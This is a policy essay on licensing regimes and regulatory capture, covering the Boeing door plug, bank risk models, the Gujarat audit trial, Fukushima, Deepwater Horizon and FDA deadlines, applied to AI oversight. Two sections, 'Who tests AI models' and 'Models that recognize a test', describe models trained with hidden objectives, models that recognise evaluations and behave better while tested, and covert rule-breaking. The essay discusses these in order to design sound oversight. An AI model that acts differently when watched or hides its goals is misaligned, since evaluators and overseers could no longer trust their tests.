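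In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. Boeing factory workers had removed the panel during a repair and put it back without the bolts that held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its workers properly. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) adds that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" faults in how it handled the removal of parts.

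The accident is weak evidence about the 2020 law, whose main limits are on design approval, because the fault arose in the factory. It is better evidence that taking a check back from the license holder does little good if the government performs it too late to see the fault. Every finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, and in 2019 the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing these for the 737 MAX. A government inspector, not a Boeing employee, had therefore signed off the aircraft that lost its panel. By then the cabin wall hid the spot where the bolts were missing, and Boeing had no record of the removal.

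The FAA has since returned this power in stages. In 2022 it renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years instead of the usual five, to press for improvements, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). In May 2025 it renewed the authority for another three years. That September it let Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 it restored the power for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft because, in eight months of data, production quality was comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates (FAA, 2026).

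Alternating checks between Boeing and the FAA was a sensible experiment, and few regulators try one before they hand a power back. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, and the comparison could not reveal faults that both would miss. The FAA says it will use the time it saves to inspect earlier in production, where an inspector might have seen the missing bolts. Whether it keeps up those inspections once Boeing is out of the news will be a better test of the reform than the eight-month experiment was.

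### Banks that measure their own risk

Banking regulators let banks measure the risk of their own loans. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that losses fall on the owners before they reach depositors. Under the international Basel rules, the basic requirement is 8% of each loan multiplied by a risk weight. An ordinary loan to a company without a credit rating has a standard weight of 100%, so a loan of €1 million requires €80,000 of capital. Since 2007, German banks have been allowed to calculate the weights with their own statistical models, once the supervisor approves them. If the model produces a weight of 50%, the bank needs only €40,000. Regulators hoped that capital would follow risk more closely, but they also gave each bank a reason to rate its borrowers as safe.

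In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used records of individual German loans to test what happened when banks moved to their own models. Banks made the change one portfolio at a time, so the same bank often had some loans under its own model and others under the standard weights. They could therefore compare loans within a bank, so the result could not be explained only by differences between banks that adopted models and banks that did not.

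According to a working paper version by Behn and colleagues, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models predicted. That is a large error for business loans. A bank that expects 1% of its borrowers to default, when 1.5% to 2% do, has underestimated the risk by a third to a half. An early version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that loans made under the models had higher default and loss rates than other loans but lower risk weights.

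The years after 2007 included a financial crisis, so even a model built in good faith on data from calmer years would have predicted too few defaults. But two findings suggest that honest error was not the whole explanation. Banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the models, so their lending staff seem to have known these borrowers were riskier. Underreporting was also greater at banks that had more to gain from it. Large banks benefited at the expense of small ones, which could rarely afford to build models.

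In a brief for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues argued for simpler and more transparent rules. The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, took a small step in that direction in 2017 when it adopted the output floor. A bank may still use its models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights give. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must count €72.5 billion.

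The committee first planned to phase in the floor between 2022 and 2027. The European Union only started in 2025, at 50%. It raised the floor to 55% in 2026 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030, with easier treatment for some loans until the end of 2032. Britain plans to start in 2027. It is too early to judge whether the floor works, but the delays and exceptions are a sign of pressure against it. The floor limits what a bank can gain from a dishonest estimate, though it doesn't make the estimates more honest. Limiting that gain may be the more realistic aim when the regulator can't check the models in detail.

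### The Gujarat audit trial

The best evidence on how to keep hired auditors honest comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state pollution board and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the board. The rules already contained safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests many auditors did not take all the measurements.

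The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random 20% of the sites, without warning, and repeated the measurements. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
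- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their figures matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also backchecked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had reported about 85% of readings within the limits, but the backchecks found only 56%.

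The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Adjusting for plants that never filed a report reduced the estimated drop from 23 percentage points to 19. The same audit firms were more truthful at plants under the new system than at their other plants, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in water pollution. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest reports changed behavior only where the board was likely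 to act on them. The board threatened closure or cut off power and water in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

This is the strongest direct test of whether better design can fix a failure of licensing, and the new design mostly worked. The old system had looked strict on paper for over a decade, but it failed because plants chose and paid their own auditors and nobody repeated the measurements. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

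The trial can't show which part of the package was responsible for its effect. Reported pollution levels jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomized. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the engineers who did the backchecks might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. The pollution board adopted random assignment more widely in 2015, but it would take new backchecks to establish whether the reports have stayed accurate.

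Conditions in Gujarat were also favorable. Dozens of audit firms were available, and a new one could learn a textile plant in a day. There was a clear standard for accuracy, because two engineers who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar results. The regulator was willing to punish plants, and had cut off utilities to about a tenth of them in the year before the trial. An AI licensing regime could easily adopt the payment rules, but it would lack most of these conditions.

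### Who tests AI models

AI developers run most of the tests for dangerous capabilities themselves. They choose the tests, decide what score counts as dangerous under their own safety frameworks, and publish a summary when they release a model. A developer is therefore much like a bank that uses its own risk model, except that no supervisor has to approve the developer's methods first.

Outside evaluators also test some systems before release. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart are publicly funded and have voluntary agreements with leading companies. METR, a nonprofit research group, has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although the companies have given it free access and computing credits. These arrangements avoid the direct conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits. But evaluators still need a company's permission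 to see its next model, so they may hesitate to offend the company.

The terms of access can be restrictive. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it had access to the model for four weeks before release and could read the model's written reasoning, which many evaluators can't. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it.

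An Anthropic experiment shows how much an auditor's access can matter. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model as a customer would, failed. Four teams and one model make a small sample, but the result is what one would expect, since an auditor who can only question a model cannot inspect what is inside it, just as an aircraft inspector cannot see behind the cabin's wall panels once they are on.

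### Models that recognize a test

In Gujarat, plant operators knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. An AI model may be able to recognize a test and behave differently during it, without any help from its developer. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test material from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Models have improved greatly since then, in the spring of 2025.

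Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that special training had reduced covert rule-breaking by the model o3 from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The training also made the model more likely to state in its reasoning that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it did so. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Anthropic tested the effect more directly that autumn by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The International AI Safety Report concluded in early 2026 that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

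This weakens the case for copying Gujarat directly. If a model recognizes both the audit and the backcheck, the two results will agree and both will be wrong. A backcheck for AI would have to use a different kind of evidence, such as records of how the model behaves with real customers or an examination of its internal activity. The developer controls access to this evidence, so the license would have to guarantee that access.

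### Proposals for independent auditors

Several proposals would turn today's voluntary testing into a profession. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices, which goes further than testing finished models. Boeing's door panel failure supports this wider scope, since the fault lay in how the factory kept its records. The paper's authors come from more than two dozen organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and an insurance business. They have relevant experience, but some of their employers could also gain money or influence from an auditing requirement.

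In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the results these regulators must achieve and could withdraw their licenses if they failed. Similarly, SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have given developers some protection against lawsuits if they chose to be certified by an approved private body. Competition between private regulators might attract expertise that a government agency can't afford. But if developers choose and pay their regulator, it has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat, for whom the threat of losing their licenses achieved little until somebody checked their work.

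A licensing law could avoid this by charging all developers a fee, paying auditors from the common fund and letting the regulator assign them. Random assignment would be less effective than it was in Gujarat because few groups can test the most advanced models, and an auditor may need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year when they have to learn a complex business. Rotating auditors every few years would then limit how close they become to the company, though with so few available, the same people would soon be working together again.

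The regulator would also need a way to tell good auditors from bad ones when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. One approach, close to a theoretical proposal that Duflo and colleagues cite, is to plant a problem and see whether the auditor reports it. Anthropic's experiment with the hidden goal shows that this is possible for AI. The regulator could occasionally give auditors a model with a known flaw, without telling them which model it was, and base part of their pay on whether they found the flaw. This would test auditors' skill and honesty on the kinds of flaws the regulator had thought to plant, but it would be a weaker test of how they would handle dangers that nobody has yet imagined.

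## Regulators who depend on those they regulate

The new audits in Gujarat worked partly because the pollution board wanted accurate reports and was willing to punish the worst polluters. A regulator may be less willing if it relies on the industry for information, for its budget or for its staff's next jobs, or if it answers to a government that wants the industry to grow. Any of these ties can lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves the industry's interest instead of the public's.

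### Why a small industry can outbid the public

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. One of his examples is the quota on American oil imports, which he estimated cost the country at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, too little to make most of them study oil policy or change their vote. But the refiners and oil producers gained enough to pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions. A politician who refused favors to ten large industries would make determined enemies of them all, and few voters would notice the savings.

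Stigler thought the refiners preferred a quota to a cash subsidy because a subsidy would have attracted new refiners to share it. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter it, and licensing is an obvious way to get it. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had admitted no new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Railroads used safety rules in a similar way against trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

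Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his examples. He tested whether 11 occupations won licensing earlier in states where they were larger and more concentrated in cities. Only nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, although all nine were in the direction he expected. A critic writing for ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler also wrote mainly about prices and competition, so his theory is less useful for judging whether an industry can get a safety rule relaxed.

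Researchers have since described several ways an industry can influence its regulators. Officials may go easy on a company that could later hire them. They may depend on the industry for the facts they need to write a rule, or on fees that rise with the industry's size. They can also come to share its outlook after years of working with its people, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Such an official may sincerely believe the industry's view is the sensible one, and a ban on gifts or job offers would not change that belief.

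### What would count as proof

In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a company president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney predicted that the older such a commission became, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of regulatory capture. But as Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

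They set a stricter standard with three parts. Anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest required, in terms that others could dispute. Second, they should show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. Third, they should show that the industry deliberately sought this change and plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing a motive is not enough, and neither is showing that the industry benefited, because almost any rule benefits somebody.

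This standard is very hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the airline board comes closest, but even there they call proof of the industry's influence elusive. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* objects that their definition depends on identifying the public interest, which people rarely agree on. The standard probably misses some real capture, as Carpenter and Moss accept, but it guards against treating every regulatory failure as proof of corruption.

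Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation worse than it could be, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. Weak capture is normally a reason to repair a license. For a very dangerous technology, though, a ban is also an option, and a weakly captured license could be better than no rules but worse than a ban.

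Capture can make rules tighter or looser. Stigler worried about rules that shut out competitors, while Carpenter and Moss think most plausible recent cases are "corrosive," meaning that the industry gets rules relaxed or left unenforced. A rule sincerely meant to improve safety can also protect large companies by accident. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the examples of drug testing and the 2010 American banking reforms, which large firms could afford more easily than small ones.

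### The same bank under two supervisors

Capture is difficult to measure because companies often choose their regulator. If banks under a lenient supervisor fail more often, the supervisor may have been careless, or risky banks may have sought it out. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by comparing state and federal supervision of the same banks. Under a 1994 American law, state and federal supervisors took turns examining many state-chartered banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. Because the turns followed a set schedule, there was no reason to expect a bank to be in worse condition when federal examiners arrived. Comparing each bank with itself also controlled for lasting differences between banks.

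Both supervisors used the same scale, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in serious trouble. In the 2013 version of the study, which covers 1996 to 2010, Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades. They also made 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. On average, a switch from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of its usual variation over time. The gap was widest in the score for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also began to adjust their books in the six months before a federal visit, so the true difference may be larger.

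Banks were more likely to get into severe trouble later if federal examiners had rated them much more harshly than state examiners had. An increase of one standard deviation in this gap was associated with a 40% higher likelihood. A stricter rating isn't necessarily a better one, and the researchers could not prove that leniency caused the trouble, but the pattern suggests that state supervisors often acted too late.

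State examiners seem to have been lenient mainly out of concern for the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners and the federal ones was about 50% wider. States that spent more of their budget on training had stricter examiners. The study found no evidence that examiners were lenient in the hope of a job in finance. Examiners were stricter in states where they more often moved to financial companies, which the researchers take as a sign that those examiners were more capable.

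That last result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers counted job moves from résumés posted online and averaged them by state, so they could not see how examiners treated banks that were about to hire them. A 2012 draft by Agarwal and colleagues had concluded that capture by local industry could explain some of the differences between states. Leniency in a recession would look much like capture, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard it is capture only if the banks worked to bring it about. A supervisor who fears for local jobs may spare a bank without any lobbying, and banning banks from offering jobs to supervisors would not prevent that.

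The rotation itself weakened supervision. Before it began, both supervisors oversaw these banks in every period. Once they took turns, the banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Congress introduced the rotation to reduce paperwork, but it also meant that the stricter supervisor was absent from every other examination.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

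On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant. The plant's main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power.

In July 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made. It reported that the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but did not specifically instruct it to take any. An older advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told power companies that they need not plan for a long blackout, then asked the companies to write the justification. The parliamentary commission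 concluded that TEPCO had used its close relationship with regulators to weaken the rules.

This nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the commission described deliberate efforts by the industry as well as the regulator's failure. But the government also had its own reason to want nuclear power, since Japan has little oil or gas. Officials had promised the public that the reactors were safe, so admitting a serious danger would have embarrassed the ministry as well as the company.

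Parliament replaced the agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The new law restricted the commission's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Most of the first staff came from the old agency, which was hard to avoid because few other people in Japan had the necessary knowledge.

The new regulator has been much stricter. It required every reactor to meet new standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power before restarting. By early 2026 only about 15 had restarted, compared with 54 in operation before the accident, although court cases, local opposition and owners' decisions to close old plants explain part of the difference. The regulator barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, from 2021 until the end of 2023 because of security failures. In November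 2024 it formally refused a restart under the new standards for the first time, because there might be an active fault beneath the reactor, at Tsuruga.

However, the authority has lost control of the limit on how long reactors may run. After Fukushima, Japan limited a reactor's life to 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20. When fuel prices rose in 2022, the government wanted to keep old reactors running longer. A 2023 law moved the limit from the regulator's statute to one administered by the economy ministry, which promotes nuclear power, and let owners exclude years when a reactor was shut down for reasons such as safety reviews. The authority's five commissioners approved its part in the change by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said that the change was not based on new scientific knowledge and did not improve safety. The authority must still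 approve aging reactors at regular intervals, so it can close an unsafe one.

The regulator still depends on companies for data. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have manipulated the earthquake data it had submitted for its Hamaoka plant. The authority, which had learned of the problem from a whistleblower, suspended its review. Separating the regulator from the ministry made it more willing to refuse companies, but didn't give it an independent way to check everything they told it.

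### Offshore drilling in the United States

The American government had a similar conflict of interest in offshore oil. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and regulated safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history.

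A presidential commission found that the agency had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" and lacked resources and technical expertise, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Its funding had stayed level while deepwater drilling grew rapidly for two decades, according to a summary by ARCUS, a consortium of Arctic researchers. Some inspectors were also personally close to the industry. The department's inspector general reported in 2010 that one in Louisiana had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company. ThinkProgress reported that the commission also criticized the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for drilling while its technical committees wrote safety standards.

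It is less clear whether this amounted to capture. Carpenter and Moss cite a chapter by the political scientist Christopher Carrigan among their evidence that people diagnose capture too often. Carrigan argued that the agency had largely followed elected politicians, who wanted domestic oil and the revenue from it. If he is right, shielding inspectors from oil companies would not have been enough, because the pressure also came from Congress and the White House.

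In 2010 and 2011 the department split the agency into one part that collected revenue, one that handled leasing and one that enforced safety. The commission had wanted Congress to go further and create a safety agency whose director would serve a fixed term that didn't coincide with the presidential election cycle. Congress never did, and the split still rested on orders from the Secretary of the Interior.

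The new safety bureau had mixed results. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated accidents and enforced the rules. The department tightened its well-control rules that year, relaxed several of them in 2019 under a new president and restored some in 2023 under the next. American waters have not had another blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, but such disasters are too rare for this to be strong evidence that the reforms worked.

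The division lasted about fifteen years. On July 10, 2026, the Secretary of the Interior signed the order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, which reunited leasing and safety in a single bureau. Revenue collection stayed separate. The order gives two main reasons: separate bureaus had duplicated managers and computer systems, and reviews of the disaster had blamed the companies' operations rather than the old agency's structure. Under the order, the safety rules written since 2010 remain in force and the new director must expand inspections. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators warned the merger could harm safety and environmental oversight.

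The department's account of the disaster is incomplete. Companies made the errors that led to the blowout, but a safety regulator exists to catch such errors, and the commission also found the regulator unprepared. Keeping revenue separate preserves part of the reform, but the new director will again be responsible for both expanding drilling and stopping unsafe drilling. According to the order, the merger should also help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. Nobody can yet know whether inspections will suffer.

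Separation had clearer benefits in Japan than in the United States, and it held up better. One likely reason is that Japan wrote the division into statute and gave the regulator power to keep plants closed. In the United States, one Secretary's order created the division and another reversed most of it. Even in Japan, the government recovered some control once it badly needed the electricity. The pressure to favor an industry the country relies on therefore looks inherent, but how easily officials can act on it depends on design.

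### AI companies and their future regulator

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. By Stigler's reasoning, frontier developers can also organize more easily because there are few of them, provided they want the same thing.

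For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of the industry's influence, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies affect which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence on academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals at the expense of others. The interviews are useful for listing possible channels of influence, but the opinions of 17 people cannot show how much any channel changed a policy.

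*Brainrot* (2026) argues that company-led work has helped decide which AI risks get priority, and that addiction and the loss of human skills have received too little attention as a result. A regulator could be strict about every risk it covers and still be captured in this sense, if the industry had effectively chosen those risks.

AI companies' spending on political influence has grown quickly. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent about the same in 2025, and Meta spent some $26 million on lobbying for all its interests. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to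 a rival group that backs candidates who favor safeguards.

The money has not always bought results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although large parts of the industry had supported the ban. But as with Japan's reactors, people who lost in one part of government could try another. In December President Trump signed an order that pursued a similar aim through lawsuits and conditions on federal funds.

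The most common objection to licensing AI is that established companies would use it to shut out rivals. A $10 million safety review is a small expense for a company that spends a billion dollars on a model, but it could stop a startup. When Altman asked the Senate to require licenses in 2023, critics suspected him of trying to shut out rivals. His reversal two years later doesn't show whether they were right, because a company might welcome a license that holds back its competitors and oppose one that delays its own products. Exempting smaller models would protect most startups, but not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

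Other industries might also try to capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, among others. These groups could press a regulator to deny licenses to useful systems in the name of safety. Their influence would make licensing stricter but would not necessarily improve safety. For example, a model that can draft wills cheaply is not especially likely to help anyone build a weapon.

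Governments have conflicting interests in AI. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI. In June 2025 the department dropped the word "safety" from the center's name and made the center the industry's main point of contact in the government. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed an agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 to explore the use of its models in public services and investment in data centers.

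These arrangements resemble the Japanese one before Fukushima, with the testers inside a ministry that wants the industry to succeed. However, neither testing body can grant or refuse a license. Their findings may embarrass a company or a minister, but do not by themselves keep a product off the market. If legislators gave either body a veto, its superiors would have a much stronger reason to influence its results.

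People also move between these bodies and the companies they test. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute while prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. These moves are not evidence that anyone altered a test or a policy. The bank study suggests that examiners whom the industry wants to hire may be better at their work.

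A strict rule against such moves, like the one Japan adopted for its nuclear officials, could leave an AI regulator without enough experts. Britain has tried to compete for them by advertising technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for its civil service but far below what leading AI companies pay. A regulator could recruit from the companies but require new staff to sell their shares and keep them away from their former employers' models for a few years. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so few staff would be free to examine any one of them.

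## Deadlines, rivals and the safety rules of AI companies

Safeguards can weaken even when nobody has captured the regulator and every license holder intends to obey the rules. People under pressure to save time and money look for small savings, each of which may be harmless by itself. If nobody can see how much safety margin is left, they may keep cutting back until there is an accident.

### How work moves toward the limit

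*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a hazardous workplace as a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can do beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid exhaustion. Both tend to bring the work closer to an accident. Managers can see in the accounts how close they are to bankruptcy, and workers know when they are overloaded, but people often discover the accident boundary only by crossing it.

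Backup safeguards can hide the decline. If a chemical plant has four protections against a leak and one stops working, nothing leaks, so nobody notices. Rasmussen concluded that such defenses are likely to decay wherever the pressure to save money dominates. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. People in separate departments had changed the docking procedure, accepted too much cargo and too many passengers, and put the crew under time pressure. None of them could easily see how their decisions combined. The bridge had no light to show whether the doors were shut, although captains had asked the company for one.

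Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. If a company widens the safety margin, people adapt and use up the extra room. A safety campaign works only while it is as strong as the pressure to economize. He thought it more promising to show people where the safety boundary is and let them practice working near it.

He drew the model largely from inquiries into disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Nobody holds an inquiry into a company that kept its safeguards under the same pressure, so the model explains how safety practices can decay but not how often they do.

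In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people can examine a danger repeatedly and still come to accept it. The American space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from leaking through the joints of its booster rockets. From 1981 on, engineers found that gas had damaged some of the seals on shuttle flights, which the design did not allow for. They analyzed the damage, decided that the remaining protection was enough and approved the next flight. Each safe return made similar or slightly worse damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

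On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying, because cold weather would stiffen the seals. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was below freezing. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

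Vaughan found that the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures for accepting risks, so an inspector who checked only for broken rules would have found little. An inspector who judged the seals against a fixed baseline would have found more. NASA changed its management after the accident, but in 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up because insulating foam had struck its wing. Foam had hit earlier shuttles without causing a disaster, and the investigators recognized the same pattern as in the first accident.

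The security researcher Johann Rehberger sees something similar in companies that let AI models act without a human check. In his account, which Willison (2025) summarized in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, companies gradually become less careful because "it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

### Drug reviews before a deadline

Time pressure is hard to study because it usually occurs alongside other pressures. Drug approval allows a cleaner test because the FDA works to deadlines that researchers can look up.

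In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to review applications faster. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the FDA was promising decisions on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law required the FDA to meet these deadlines, but Congress had to renew the fees every five years, so the agency had a strong reason to keep its promise.

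*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched together in the last weeks before the FDA's review deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Manufacturers were also more likely to discontinue at least one dosage form of these drugs. However, few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimates were rough. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

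FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that their own analysis found no statistically significant difference. The researchers corrected their data and maintained that a link remained. The original ratios are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect.

Later work supports the basic pattern. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines, and that drugs approved just before them had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The difficulty of reviewing some drugs does not seem to fully explain these higher rates. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so more of them would reach the last weeks, but drugs approved after the deadline took even longer and had lower rates of these problems.

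The problem also appears without a formal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods had more serious side effects, including more deaths, and the pattern was strongest for the drugs regulators had rushed most. About 20% of approvals came in the December surges, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). Cohen and colleagues think regulators hurry to meet internal targets tied to the calendar.

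A legislature can lengthen or abolish a deadline, so this problem is partly correctable. In 2012 the FDA gave itself two more months to review new drugs by starting the clock later. But the December surges suggest that officials will hurry to meet some date even if no law sets one. Deadlines also get good drugs to patients sooner, and these studies did not measure how many people the faster reviews helped. In a licensing regime, an official who lacks the evidence to decide by the due date should be able to extend the review without having to justify the delay as if it were a failure, and a missed date should never count as approval.

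### AI safety rules without a licensor

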